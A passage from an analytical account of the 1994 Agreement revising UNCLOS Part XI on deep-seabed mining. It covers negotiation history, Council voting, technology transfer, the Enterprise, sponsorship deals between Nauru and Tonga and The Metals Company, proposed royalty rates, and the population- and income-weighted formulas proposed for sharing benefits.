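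The second phase was open to every government, and as many as 90 delegations took part. There were fifteen rounds in all. The UN kept no official records and issued only informal notes, in English. Delegates could therefore test ideas without committing their governments, but lawyers who disagree about the text have no authoritative drafting history to consult.

In August 1993 delegates from eleven countries circulated an anonymous draft that became known as the Boat Paper. Five were industrial countries (Australia, Britain, Germany, Italy and the United States) and six were developing countries (Brazil, Fiji, Indonesia, Jamaica, Kenya and Nigeria). A catalogue note at Dalhousie University describes the paper as controversial and mentions a reply that the International Ocean Institute helped to write. Sierra Leone also submitted a draft. The Boat Paper still became the working text within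 months.

On 16 November 1993 Guyana became the sixtieth state to ratify, which gave the negotiators a year before the Convention entered into force. By August 1994 there were 64 ratifications, and only Iceland's was from a developed country, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–26 August 1994* (1994). Delegates had put off the two hardest subjects, the Enterprise and voting in the Council, until they could see the rest of the deal, and they largely settled both in April 1994.

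The General Assembly adopted the Agreement on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none. The UN General Assembly's *101st Meeting* (1994) lists seven abstentions: Colombia, Nicaragua, Panama, Peru, Russia, Thailand and Venezuela. Russia complained that the Agreement set no firm limit on the costs of an Authority that would have no real work for at least 15 years. Russia also thought the text treated existing investors unfairly over annual fees. The United States, which had forced the 1982 vote on the Convention, co-sponsored the resolution.

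### The rules before and after

The new rules are in nine short sections of an annex, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994). These are the main changes:

| Subject and section | 1982 rules | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology transfer (5) | Contractors had to sell mining technology to the Enterprise if it could not buy it on the open market | This duty no longer applies. Buyers use the open market or joint ventures, and the Authority may ask contractors and their sponsors to cooperate |
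| The Enterprise (2) | Members would lend half the cost of its first mine and guarantee the rest | Members need not finance any mine. The Enterprise must begin with joint ventures |
| Council voting (3) | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | Two-thirds, unless a majority of any of four chambers objects. Consensus remains for the most sensitive subjects |
| Review (4) | A conference 15 years after mining began could lead to changes that bound every member | No conference. The Assembly may review the system at any time if the Council recommends it |
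| Production (6) | A ceiling tied to nickel consumption, with 38,000 tons reserved for the Enterprise | No ceiling or reserved quantity. World trade rules apply, including those on subsidies |
| Help for land-based producers (7) | A compensation system, with the source of money undecided | An assistance fund that can use only miners' payments and voluntary contributions |
| Payments (8) | A $1 million annual fee from the start of the contract, then fixed charges or profit shares | No fixed rates. They must be "within the range" of those for similar mines on land |

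The Council's chambers gave industrial states the protection Malone had wanted in 1982. Under the old rules, the United States would have needed nine allies to block a three-quarters decision. Under the 1994 rules, it would need only two if it joined and took its seat among the large consumers. Developing states also obtained a chamber, after a dispute that lasted into the final months, but theirs is much larger, so blocking a decision takes far more votes.

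Applications to mine have a separate rule, which favours miners. If the Authority's technical commission recommends a plan of work, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber. Two of the four investor states could therefore prevent the rejection of a plan that the other 34 members opposed. If the Council does nothing for 60 days, the plan is normally approved. Formally, this protects applicants slightly less than the 1982 rule, which required consensus to reject a plan. However, if the commission turns a plan down, the applicant no longer needs a three-quarters majority in the Council to overrule the commission.

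The Agreement also addressed Reagan's complaint about access for companies that had stayed outside the treaty. The private consortia could obtain exploration contracts on terms similar to those of the registered pioneers. If a sponsoring state certified that a consortium had spent at least $30 million, a tenth of it on the site it wanted to explore, the Authority would treat the consortium as financially and technically qualified.

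The 1994 Agreement ended the review conference, through which three-quarters of the members could have rewritten the system for the rest. Any change to Part XI now needs the Council's approval, and a single objection there can block it. The Assembly must also preserve the principle of common heritage in any review, so neither side can use a review to remove the foundation of the regime.

### Money, deadlines and land-based producers

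Most of the savings went to governments and miners. The negotiators adopted an "evolutionary approach", under which the Authority would set up its organs only as it needed them. The Secretariat does the Enterprise's work, which for now consists mostly of following metal markets, technology and research. The Council must consider making the Enterprise independent of the Secretariat when it approves another operator's first mine or receives an application for a joint venture with the Enterprise. If joint ventures make commercial sense, the Council must then grant that independence. The Agreement also puts the Enterprise under the same obligations as contractors, which leaves little room for the ten years without payments that the 1982 statute allowed.

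The UN budget covered the Authority's administrative costs until the end of 1997, and members' contributions have covered them since. A new Finance Committee of 15 people advises on the budget and on the rules for sharing benefits. The five largest contributors have guaranteed seats until the Authority can cover its administrative costs without members' contributions, and the committee decides matters of substance by consensus. Any one of those contributors can therefore hold up a sharing formula before it reaches the Council, which also requires consensus.

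Under the 1982 rules, a contractor that spent ten years preparing to mine would have owed $10.5 million in fees over that time. A contractor now owes much less before mining starts. The Agreement itself requires $250,000 for an exploration application and the same for an application to mine, and the annual fee begins only with production. If the Authority later changes the payment system, existing contractors can keep their old terms. Exploration contracts last 15 years, and the Council must extend them if a contractor has acted in good faith but the market does not justify mining.

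The negotiators also wanted to stop the Council from delaying miners by never writing the rules. Under section 1, paragraph 15, a state whose company intends to apply to mine can ask the Council to complete the regulations within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, the Council "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the applicant's plan, using the treaty's general terms and any existing rules. Nauru invoked this provision in 2021.

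Land-based producers lost the production ceiling, their most definite protection. Cuba, which mines nickel, told the Assembly that it would suffer from seabed competition and that the new text had altered the passages protecting it. The trade rules partly replace the ceiling. A contractor that accepts a prohibited subsidy violates the fundamental terms of its contract, so a rich government cannot lawfully pay its company to undersell a mine in Cuba or Zambia. Chile, a copper exporter, wanted governments to uphold this ban. The ban does not protect land-based producers from a seabed mine that is cheaper to run.

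The assistance fund is a weak substitute for the production ceiling that the Agreement removed. It receives a share of whatever remains after the Authority has paid its administrative expenses, and the Council decides the size of that share. The Agreement specifies where the money comes from but does not require member governments to contribute.

### What remains of the duty to share technology

Article 144, which commits the Authority and its members to promote technology transfer and training, is still in force. Section 5 of the annex adds a procedure for when the Enterprise or a developing state cannot obtain mining technology. Once the Authority establishes that the buyer has tried and failed, it may ask contractors and their sponsoring states to help the buyer obtain the technology on "fair and reasonable commercial terms and conditions". Governments undertake to cooperate "fully and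 effectively" and to ensure that the contractors they sponsor do the same.

Stoll finds the new duty wider than the old one in some respects. Developing states can benefit in their own right, whereas the Brazilian clause limited them to the reserved half of a contractor's own area. The duty also no longer expires ten years after the Enterprise's first production.

But the duty is much weaker, because contractors no longer promise in their contracts to supply their technology. Section 5 requires only cooperation "in facilitating the acquisition" of the technology, "consistent with the effective protection of intellectual property rights". Stoll reads this last phrase as entitling the owner to the full market price. It also excludes measures that breach international patent standards, so a government could no longer go as far as the 1982 wording might have allowed. TRIPS permits compulsory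 licences, but only under detailed conditions.

Enforcing even this reduced duty would be difficult. The Authority "may" ask for cooperation, but it doesn't have to. The Seabed Disputes Chamber, a court that hears cases under Part XI, generally cannot review how the Authority uses its discretion. Stoll thinks the Chamber could at most check whether the Authority applied reasonable standards and stayed within its powers. He also concludes that the Enterprise has no right to sue the Authority for failing to act. The arbitration procedure for disputes about a contractor's price disappeared with the old article.

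The duty probably requires governments and contractors to respond to a request in good faith, help the buyer find suppliers and negotiate seriously over a licence at the market price. They do not have to provide technology at a discount, and suppliers outside the seabed industry have no obligation to the buyer. A buyer has little need of section 5 if several firms will sell it a licence it can afford. If the only owner refuses, the buyer gets diplomatic support under the section but no sure way to obtain the technology.

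The Agreement relies on joint ventures to do better. Stoll points out that one partner can run all the equipment in a venture without showing the other any blueprints. To address this, offshore oil contracts often require the operator to share information, train the partner's staff and let them take part in the work. Staff who gain skills this way can use them elsewhere, but the partner gets no right to use the technology in another mine. A joint venture would therefore give the Enterprise income and some experience before it could run a mine alone.

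Stoll nevertheless calls the removal of the 1982 article "certainly a good idea", because the article had been one of the biggest obstacles to the treaty. He considers the new rules imperfect for both sides, since poorer states depend on the goodwill of others and contractors may still have to help when another company refuses to sell.

### How governments rewrote the treaty without amending it

The negotiators considered four legal routes in 1993, including a protocol that would have amended UNCLOS openly, an agreement on how to interpret it, and a temporary regime until mining became feasible. They called the result an agreement on "implementation", although it provides that several articles "shall not apply". The key provision is Article 2, which requires governments to read the Agreement and Part XI as a single instrument and gives the Agreement priority wherever the two conflict.

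The difficulty was how to bind the states that had already ratified the 1982 text. If they had stayed with the old rules while industrial states joined under the new ones, the treaty would have contained two incompatible seabed regimes. The drafters dealt with this in three ways:

- **Later members.** Any state that ratified UNCLOS after 28 July 1994 automatically accepted the Agreement too. No state could join the Agreement without joining UNCLOS.
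- **Earlier members.** A state that had already ratified could sign the Agreement under a simplified procedure. It then became bound on 28 July 1995 unless it objected in writing, so its government did not have to ratify a second time.
- **Provisional application.** States that had voted for the Agreement would apply it from 16 November 1994, the day UNCLOS entered into force, unless they gave notice that they would not.

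Silence therefore counted as consent in two of the three cases, but only after a government had signed or voted. Mexico refused to accept this. Its delegate voted for the Agreement but said that the Senate, which had approved the original treaty, would have to approve the changes before Mexico applied them, even provisionally. A state that had already joined the original treaty but never accepted the Agreement formally remained on the 1982 terms.

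The Agreement would enter into force 30 days after 40 states accepted it. At least seven of them had to be states that Resolution II of 1982 identified as investors in seabed mining, and at least five of those seven had to be developed countries, so developing states could not bring the Agreement into force by themselves. If too few of these investors had joined by 16 November 1998, provisional application would end and members would be left with the 1982 rules that the industrial states rejected. Iran objected that five developed countries were too few, since other major industrial states could still stay out.

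The seven were Germany, Italy, India, France, China, Japan and the Netherlands. The Dutch ratified last, on 28 June 1996, and the Agreement entered into force on 28 July with only the minimum number of developed investors. Russia and Britain joined in 1997, Belgium and the European Community in 1998, and Canada in 2003. Australia had ratified in October 1994 to become an original member.

The Agreement did not cause every one of these ratifications. India and China had never objected to the treaty as the Western states had, and many governments also wanted its rules on fishing and coastal zones. The link is clearest for Germany and Britain, which had refused to sign in 1982, and for Italy, whose delegate said the Agreement removed the obstacles to ratification.

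### Whether the Agreement gutted Part XI or saved it

Iran's delegate argued that the Agreement kept the principle of common heritage but removed the main means of carrying it out, an Enterprise able to mine on an equal footing with other operators. He could hardly imagine the Enterprise competing without its guaranteed nickel quota and funding. Namibia accepted joint ventures but warned other governments not to use them to delay the Enterprise.

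The legal scholars Jaeckel, Ardron and Gjerde, in *Sharing benefits of the common heritage of mankind*, agree that the Agreement weakened several provisions on distributing benefits. They doubt that an independent Enterprise is feasible without money from governments. They also point out that the Agreement gives the contractor that surveyed a reserved area the first right to become the Enterprise's partner there. If the Enterprise does not apply to work the area within 15 years, the contractor can apply for it, as long as it offers the Enterprise a share in a joint venture. A company could then hold mining rights in both halves of its original site. The 15 years cannot run out until the Enterprise has been independent for that long, so no contractor has yet been able to use this rule.

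Italy, China and Malaysia told the Assembly that the principle had survived, and the text supports them on several points. No state can claim the Area, and miners still need a contract from the Authority and must still pay for what they take. The duties to share the proceeds fairly and to offer a second site are unchanged. Austria's delegate thought that, without the major industrial countries, UNCLOS would have remained a "mere torso".

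Compared with the 1982 rules on paper, developing states lost a funded mine, a legal claim to technology and a limit on competing seabed production. But the funding depended on rich governments that had not joined, and the claim to technology bound only contractors under the treaty, when most of their likely home states had not ratified it. Under the old text, probably nobody would have honoured these rights. The stronger argument is therefore that the Agreement saved the regime, and with it poorer states' claim to a share of the income.

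Developing states might have obtained more in return. The talks had reopened the package deal and given them a second chance to write a sharing formula into the treaty while industrial states still wanted something from them, but the Agreement includes no such formula.

Governments disagreed on what the principle meant. On the day of the vote, Russia's delegate said that all states could use the seabed's minerals on an equal footing and that no group of states could control the activities of others. Indonesia's delegate replied, at the request of members of the Group of 77, that mining could take place only under UNCLOS and the Agreement.

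Developing states also made their concessions before developed states had delivered anything. Sri Lanka called on developed states to match the flexibility of the Group of 77, and Mexico would not sign until it saw firmer signs that they would ratify. The Agreement did not penalize governments that helped rewrite the treaty and then stayed out. The United States was one of the countries behind the Boat Paper, and it has never ratified UNCLOS.

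## The Enterprise, reserved areas and technology since 1994

Developing states have had no revenue to share because no mining has taken place, but the 1994 Agreement also left them benefits that did not depend on revenue: the Enterprise, the reserved areas, training places and help in obtaining technology. By 2026 several small states were sponsoring exploration in reserved areas and contractors were training people from developing countries, but the Enterprise had a staff of two and no mine.

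### The Enterprise inside the Secretariat

For most of this period, the Enterprise's interim director-general was a member of the Authority's Secretariat. The office's tasks under the 1994 Agreement included evaluating data on reserved areas and assessing offers of joint ventures.

In 2012 Nautilus Minerals, a Canadian company, made the first offer of a joint venture with the Enterprise, to develop eight blocks of reserved seabed in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. In July 2013 the Council decided that it was too early to make the Enterprise independent, and the venture never started. Nautilus went bankrupt in 2019. The Polish government proposed another joint venture in 2018, and the Secretary-General appointed a special representative to look after the Enterprise's interests, but that venture did not go ahead either.

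The Council created a separate post of interim director-general in a decision published in April 2023 (International Seabed Authority, 2023). The interim director-general's latest account of the work is in the Authority's *Report on activities related to the Enterprise* (2026). The office, which consists of the interim director-general and one research assistant, is drafting internal rules so that the Council will not have to build a company from scratch if a joint venture comes along.

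The office is promoting a model in which a partner would supply capital and technology and train the Enterprise's staff, and the Enterprise would supply the reserved areas. The interim director-general showed contractors a draft agreement in Goa in September 2025. By May 2026 he was in "very encouraging" talks with an entity he did not name. But some potential partners told him they were reluctant to go further while the Authority had no mining regulations. The other route to the Enterprise's independence, an approved mine, also depends on those regulations.

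Reserved areas are almost all the Enterprise has to offer a partner, and the supply is shrinking. In September 2025 the Bahraini arm of Impossible Metals, an American start-up, applied to explore some of them. The Enterprise has first claim to such sites, but its interim director-general said he had no objection one day after the Secretary-General received word of the application. The Enterprise had no money to explore the sites itself, so he had little reason to object. He was much more worried about companies applying outside the treaty, whose claims overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres of reserved seabed, an area nearly the size of Austria.

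### Who explores the reserved areas

A developing state, or a company it sponsors, gets a reserved area already surveyed and does not have to hand over a second site. This attracted foreign companies as well as governments. Jaeckel and colleagues traced the six reserved-area contracts that the Authority had approved by 2015:

| Sponsor | Contractor | Links to other companies and states |
|---|---|---|
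| Nauru | Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) | First a subsidiary of Nautilus, later tied to another mining company, DeepGreen |
| Tonga | Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML) | A subsidiary of Nautilus |
| Kiribati | A state enterprise | South Korea's government had surveyed the site |
| Singapore | A subsidiary of the Singaporean firm Keppel | An arm of the US defence company Lockheed Martin had surveyed the site and became a minority shareholder |
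| Cook Islands | A state enterprise | The Belgian company G-TEC had surveyed the site and took part in the project |
| China | China Minmetals | Chinese, Russian and mainly eastern European state bodies had surveyed the sites |

For Singapore and the Cook Islands, the company that had given up the reserved area became a partner of the state that took it. UNCLOS does not define "developing state", so Singapore and China could use reserved areas on the same terms as Kiribati.

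The 1982 Convention requires a developing state to effectively control a company it sponsors in a reserved area. In practice, the Authority has accepted companies that are registered in the sponsoring state and subject to its laws. The arrangement between small states and private miners depends on this reading, because a foreign firm's subsidiary would not qualify if the rule required economic control.

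### What a sponsor owes

NORI and TOML first applied in 2008. Nauru then reconsidered its sponsorship because it could not pay for serious environmental damage if its contractor caused any. In 2010 it proposed that the Council ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber how far a sponsor's liability extends. The Chamber's unanimous advisory opinion of 1 February 2011 remains the main authority on the subject.

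In the Chamber's view, a sponsoring state must use its best efforts to make the contractor comply, but does not guarantee that it will. This duty, known as due diligence, requires legislation and active supervision, so a contract with the company is not enough. The sponsor also has direct duties to assist the Authority, take precautions where the science is uncertain, apply the best environmental practices, make sure the contractor assesses environmental impacts, and let victims of pollution claim compensation in its courts.

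A sponsoring state is liable only for damage caused by its own failure to meet its obligations, so victims may get nothing if the state did everything required and the contractor cannot pay. The Chamber acknowledged this gap and suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund to fill it.

Nauru had hoped for some allowance for poor countries, but the Chamber held that developing and developed sponsors generally have the same obligations. Otherwise, companies from rich countries would set up subsidiaries wherever the rules were weakest, creating sponsors "of convenience" like the flags of convenience in shipping.

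The limit on liability was enough for Nauru, an island state of about 12,000 people that renamed itself Naoero in 2026. It signed a certificate of sponsorship for NORI on 11 April 2011, and the Council approved both companies' applications that July. Nauru did not pass an International Seabed Minerals Act to organise supervision until 2015, and it replaced the Act in 2024. The Republic of Nauru's *Nauru Seabed Minerals Authority Regulations 2025* (2025) allow the national regulator to commission expert reviews of companies that want sponsorship.

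### Nauru, Tonga and The Metals Company

DeepGreen bought TOML in 2020, after Nautilus failed, and became The Metals Company in 2021. It now fully owns both contractors. Because its shares trade in New York, it has to publish its main contracts, although it may black out sensitive figures. Outsiders therefore know more about these two sponsorships than about most others.

The first *Sponsorship Agreement* (2017) between the Republic of Nauru and Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) gave Nauru no rights in the site, the nodules or the metals. Nauru invested no money, gave up almost all taxes on NORI's seabed work and promised its "best efforts" to help NORI find finance. In return, NORI would pay a fixed sum per tonne of nodules, train Nauruans and cover certain claims against Nauru under UNCLOS.

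This indemnity might give Nauru little protection when Nauru is liable. The cover is reduced to the extent that Nauru's own negligence caused the loss. Under the 2011 opinion, Nauru is liable only if it has failed in its own duties, and a failure to supervise could well count as negligence.

Both states revised their agreements in 2025, and the company's *TMC the metals Co Inc. Commitments Disclosure* gives the price per tonne that the 2017 text had blacked out:

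| Term | Nauru | Tonga |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per tonne of nodules | $2, adjusted for inflation | $2, adjusted for inflation |
| Annual administration fee | Up to $500,000 at first | $90,000, rising by up to 5 per cent a year |
| Right to buy shares in The Metals Company | 9,146,268 at $4.72 each | 1,000,000 at $5.87 each |

The sponsor of a mine processing 3 million tons of nodules a year, the size in the 1982 UN report, would receive $6 million a year. At early 2026 prices of about $18,000 a ton for nickel and $13,000 for copper, the mine's annual output of those two metals would sell for more than $1 billion, of which the sponsor's payment would be a little over half of one per cent. Nauru would still receive about $500 per inhabitant every year without investing anything. The contractor would also owe the Authority a royalty.

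The $2 is due only on nodules that the company recovers under a contract with the Authority. If it mines under an American permit, Nauru would depend on its right to buy shares and on possible "continuity payments", whose amounts the company has not published. The Metals Company's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to US regulators, ties the share purchase to American approvals and to the company's progress towards mining. Nauru would have to pay about $43 million for all the shares, or $4.72 each. It would gain about $48 million if they were trading at $10, but the right would be worthless if they were trading below $4.72. The Metals Company's *Form 8-K* (2025) for August describes similar terms for Tonga.

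In 2017 the parties to the Nauru agreement recorded that Nauru was not exposed to investment losses. In the 2025 revision they added that it might face damage to its reputation and "international responsibility and liability". The parent company now guarantees some of NORI's financial obligations.

### Equity in place of a reserved area

Companies looking for nodules must still offer a second site. For sulphides and cobalt-rich crusts, the Authority lets them offer the Enterprise a share in a future joint venture instead. Nodules lie on the seabed, but the other ores extend into the rock, so a company would have to drill before it could divide a deposit into two parts of equal value. Regulators thought drilling was too much to ask of a company that did not yet have a contract.

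The detailed terms do not exist yet, but the Enterprise would get at least 20 per cent of the venture and could raise its share to as much as 50 per cent. Half of the 20 per cent would earn profits on the same footing as the company's own shares, and the other half would pay nothing until the company had recovered its investment. With a 20 per cent stake in a venture that distributed $100 million a year, the Enterprise would receive about $10 million a year until then and $20 million a year afterwards.

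Jaeckel and colleagues found that nine of the first ten contractors for these ores chose the equity option. This option spares the contractor the cost of a second survey and postpones any payment until there are profits. It might also bring the Enterprise money sooner than a reserved area would, because a reserved area still needs exploration, equipment and a partner.

A contractor's offer of a shareholding to the Enterprise, instead of a reserved area, does not give any particular developing state a place to mine or its engineers any experience. Jaeckel and colleagues expect wider use of this option to turn the Enterprise from a mining company into a silent partner. In 2013 the Council asked its technical commission to consider extending the option to nodules. If the Council adopts that change, the Authority will probably receive few new reserved areas.

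### Training places and the technology clause

Contractors must provide and pay for training for International Seabed Authority staff and people from developing states. Under the technical commission's guidance, each contractor should train at least ten people every five years, or 62 a year across 31 contracts. In the year to March 2026, 11 contractors offered 70 new places, according to the Authority's annual report (International Seabed Authority, 2026). The places ranged from voyages on survey ships to master's degrees and engineering placements. South Korea, for example, is offering the Authority's trainees five places at sea in 2027.

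The Authority also runs its own courses. By March 2026, 276 people had earned certificates from its online programme, 123 of them from African states. A course for African diplomats and officials drew 205 applications for 26 places. These programmes train people to follow negotiations and interpret survey data, which helps governments supervise contractors. But seventy places a year, spread across all the developing members, will not give any one country the staff to run a mine.

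The 1994 clause that lets the Authority ask contractors for help with technology appears never to have been used. The technology transfer section of the 2026 report on the Enterprise describes a webinar but mentions no requests or transfers. The Authority has also helped assess Tanzania's marine technology needs, though such an assessment does not itself provide the technology.

This does not prove that contractors would refuse to help. A buyer must try the market before using the clause, and the Enterprise has no money to buy anything. States such as Nauru and Tonga do not need to buy equipment, because their contractors' parent company already has it. The clause will be properly tested only when a developing state wants to mine for itself.

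### Nauru's two-year deadline

On 25 June 2021 Nauru's president informed the Authority that NORI intended to apply to mine, which triggered a two-year deadline for the Authority to adopt regulations. The Authority had not adopted them when the deadline passed on 9 July 2023.

Governments had meanwhile disagreed about the instruction to "consider and provisionally approve" a plan if an application arrived before the rules were adopted. Some read this as a duty to approve the plan, while others thought the duty to consider it must include the power to reject it, especially since the Council also has to protect the marine environment. In March 2023 the Council declared that commercial mining should not take place without regulations. In July it set itself a new target of 2025 for adopting them and agreed to discuss the procedure if anyone applied, but it did not settle whether it could reject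 a plan.

No application came. In August 2024 the Authority ended its annual session without agreeing on the rules, and members voted 79 to 34 to replace the Secretary-General, as the Associated Press' *International Seabed Authority elects new secretary general amid concerns over deep-sea mining* (2024) reported. That November the company set 27 June 2025 as the date for NORI's application, but before then it applied to the United States instead.

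The Council missed its 2025 target for the mining regulations and did not finish them in July 2026 either. Delegates still disagreed on how to share the benefits and on whether the rules should cover all three ores or only nodules, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). Talks will resume in March 2027. At the July meeting the Council also extended NORI's exploration contract by five years, while an inquiry into the company's compliance continued under conditions set by an international tribunal. NORI could therefore still apply to the Authority, and because the two-year period has ended, it could demand a decision before the regulations are finished.

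The deadline probably made governments work faster, but it also hardened opposition. In 2022 Palau, Fiji and Samoa launched a campaign for a moratorium, and 45 countries now support a moratorium or a pause. Nauru hopes to live on income from mining, but its Pacific neighbours are among the main opponents.

### Whether sponsorship serves small states or companies

Critics can point out that a Canadian company controls two reserved areas through wholly owned subsidiaries, though it surveyed neither area for the Authority. The sponsoring states, Nauru and Tonga, have no say in the business and would receive a very small part of the proceeds. Developing states rejected a regime of licences and royalties in the 1970s because they wanted to take part in the industry. Nauru and Tonga now have something close to that regime, except that the royalty goes to the sponsor. Louisa Casson of Greenpeace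 called the extension of NORI's contract a "dangerous precedent" because the company is seeking American permission to mine the same area.

Nauru's ambassador, David Aingimea, told the Council in July 2026 that his country wanted rules that work for all states, particularly small island developing states, according to PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026). Nauru cannot finance a survey ship, let alone a mine, and the Enterprise, which was meant to make that unnecessary, has no capital. Nauru's government plans to put most of the money from its sponsorship agreement into a trust fund for future generations, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *TMC and Nauru Announce Updated Sponsorship Agreement for NORI*.

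The reply is right that small states have no better offer at present. It is less convincing if it means that private ownership is the only way in, because Kiribati and the Cook Islands hold their contracts through state enterprises. But both enterprises were among the three contractors whose performance needed continued attention, according to the technical commission in 2025. The third was a British company, so state ownership is not the only possible cause.

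Small states could have better terms even if they need private partners. A company can look for another sponsor if one asks too much. The 2011 opinion stops states from competing by offering weaker supervision, but they can still compete by accepting less money. Nauru and Tonga agreed to the same $2. The Authority could prevent this kind of competition by setting minimum terms, but Jaeckel and colleagues found no such standards, and most sponsorship agreements are confidential. When the Council was drafting its mining rules in 2023, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. and Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (2023) argued that the Authority had no power to disclose the agreements.

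## Setting the royalty and the sharing formula, 2011 to 2026

Nauru's and Tonga's agreements set a price per tonne, but the Authority's other members still do not know how much a seabed mine would earn them. That depends on how much miners pay the Authority, which the Council is negotiating as part of the mining regulations, and on how the Authority divides the money, for which the Finance Committee is drafting rules. Neither body could reuse much earlier work, because the 1994 Agreement had replaced the detailed payment terms of 1982 with general principles and the treaty never contained a sharing formula.

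Work on the regulations began in 2011, when the Council asked for a plan at Fiji's request. Fiji now campaigns for a moratorium.

### What miners would pay

Delegates have relied mainly on a financial model that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built for the Authority. It follows a single nodule mine that eventually produces 3 million dry tonnes a year. The team estimated the mine's costs and sales for each year, then tested how different payments to the Authority would affect the investor's return. The Council's working group considered four main designs:

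- a flat royalty, which takes the same percentage of the value of the metals every year
- a two-stage royalty, with a lower rate while the company is recovering its investment
- a royalty that rises with metal prices
- a smaller royalty combined with a share of the profit, much like the mixed scheme of 1982

The usual reference point is now a two-stage royalty of 2 per cent of the value of the metals for the first five years of commercial production and 6 per cent after that. Under the charge-only scheme of 1982, a miner would have paid 5 per cent for ten years and then 12 per cent.

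A royalty on value is simpler to collect than a profit share, but it does not vary with a mine's costs. If costs equal 80 per cent of sales, a 6 per cent royalty takes 30 per cent of the profit. If costs equal 95 per cent, the royalty is larger than the profit and the company loses money.

Critics object that the model starts from what investors need, so the public gets only what is left. The Institute for Advanced Sustainability Studies, a German research institute, argued that the talks had put enabling mining ahead of fair compensation for the lost minerals, according to the Renewable Natural Resources Foundation's *A Comprehensive Approach to the Payment Mechanism for Deep Seabed Mining* (2021). A study of benefit sharing by Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2025), went further. Its approach would allow mining only if it brought humanity a net benefit after counting the harm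 to deep-sea ecosystem services, which a royalty on the value of metals does not measure.

The African Group, the bloc of African members, has objected most persistently to the rates. It argues that they would bring each country very little, and that miners on land pay their governments far more once income tax is included. Several of its members, such as Zambia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, also export the metals that seabed mines would produce, so a low royalty could bring them little revenue while helping seabed mines compete with their own.

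Seabed contractors' payments are hard to compare with those of land miners because a contractor may owe income tax to its sponsoring state, not to the Authority. Sponsors can charge very little, as Nauru does. Delegates are therefore discussing an "equalisation measure", an extra payment to the Authority that would bring contractors' total payments closer to those of land miners and reduce the advantage of having a low-tax sponsor.

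The objection is strong in principle, since the 1994 Agreement requires payments comparable to those for mining on land. But higher rates would not necessarily raise more money. Some recent assessments of nodules off the Cook Islands and American Samoa suggest that a mine would struggle to make a profit at current prices. Opponents of mining often cite these assessments, but the findings weaken the case for a high royalty, because it would raise no money if it kept mines from being built.

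Governments' positions also depend on whether they expect to mine, supply miners, protect mines on land or only collect a payment, as Southern Fried Science's *What I'm watching for at this month's ISA meeting* points out. The Council's July 2026 session ended without agreement on the rates, so the 2 and 6 per cent remain proposals.

### A formula for dividing the money

The Finance Committee first looked for earlier work and found little beyond a 1971 UN report. It then commissioned the research that became Technical Study 31, the International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and other Economic Benefits from Deep-Seabed Mining* (2021). Dale Squires, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, and Michael Lodge, then the Authority's Secretary-General, were lead authors on the chapters about the formula.

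Squires and Lodge reasoned that if the minerals belong to mankind, every person has an equal claim, so a country's share should start from its population. They then gave more weight to poorer countries, as article 140 requires. Their original formula has two steps:

1. A state's weight = (average income per head ÷ the state's income per head)^η
2. A state's share = its population × its weight, divided by the total of population × weight for all member states

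The Greek letter η (eta) measures aversion to inequality. If η is 0, every weight is 1 and only population counts. If η is 1, a country with half another's income per head has twice the weight, and if η is 2, it has four times the weight.

Suppose the treaty had only three members and the Authority had $100 million to share. With $10,000 as the reference income, the weights at η = 1 are 5, 1 and 0.2. Any other reference income would give the same shares, because it cancels out. The last column uses the geometric-mean variant of the formula, which takes the square root of population × weight before calculating the shares.

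| State | Population | Income per head | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 2 | Geometric mean, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | $2,000 | $50.0m | $89.3m | $98.0m | $68.6m |
| B | 50 million | $10,000 | $25.0m | $8.9m | $2.0m | $21.7m |
| C | 50 million | $50,000 | $25.0m | $1.8m | under $0.1m | $9.7m |

The choice of η therefore matters a great deal. To avoid choosing it themselves, Squires and Lodge estimated it from members' contributions to the UN budget. They treated the contributions as an income tax and assumed that governments meant the tax to reduce every member's well-being by the same amount. On that assumption, η equals ln(1 − marginal tax rate) ÷ ln(1 − average tax rate), and they estimated η at 1.

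Squires and Lodge saw an advantage in this method because governments had negotiated the UN scale without seabed money in mind. But the formula gives exactly 1 whenever every country pays the same percentage of its income, so the estimate may show only that UN contributions are roughly proportional to national income. That is weak evidence of how governments would want to divide a windfall. Squires and Lodge offered the figure as a starting point that members could change.

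In the worked example, Ghana's average income per head in 2015–2017 was $1,488, compared with a mean of $14,359, which gives it a weight of about 9.6. Ghana had 0.44 per cent of the members' population and would receive 0.66 per cent of the money.

The original formula gave extreme results for many other countries. India's share was about 31 per cent, while the smallest member would have received less than $4 of every $100 million. Some members of the Finance Committee were uncomfortable with this spread, so Squires and Lodge added two variants. One set a minimum and maximum share for each state, and the other used the geometric mean.

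The International Seabed Authority's study concludes that any of the three would be acceptable but that the geometric mean does best on standard measures of inequality. Under its square root, however, a country with 100 times the population of an equally poor neighbour gets only 10 times the money. In the example, the payment per person falls from 89 cents to 69 cents in State A and rises from about 4 cents to 19 in rich State C. The geometric mean makes payments to states more equal, partly by giving less to poor people in large countries.

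Squires returned to the problem in an April 2025 report to the Finance Committee, *Fair, Equitable, Efficient, and Just Sharing of Royalties from Deep-Seabed Mining*. He argued that a formula should compensate countries for disadvantages beyond their control, not for every difference in income. His preferred formula multiplies population, a weight for unfair differences in income, and the UN's Multidimensional Vulnerability Index, which scores how exposed a country is to shocks. It then takes the cube root of the product, which further reduces the influence of population.

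### What each country might receive

The formulas produce percentages, and the Authority's online model divides any sum a user enters. Turning the percentages into money requires guessing how many mines will open and what they will earn. The most detailed recent attempt is in *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area* (February 2026), by the lawyer Harvey Mpoto Bombaka and the economist Ben Tippet. Greenpeace International commissioned it and campaigns for a moratorium, which both researchers also support.

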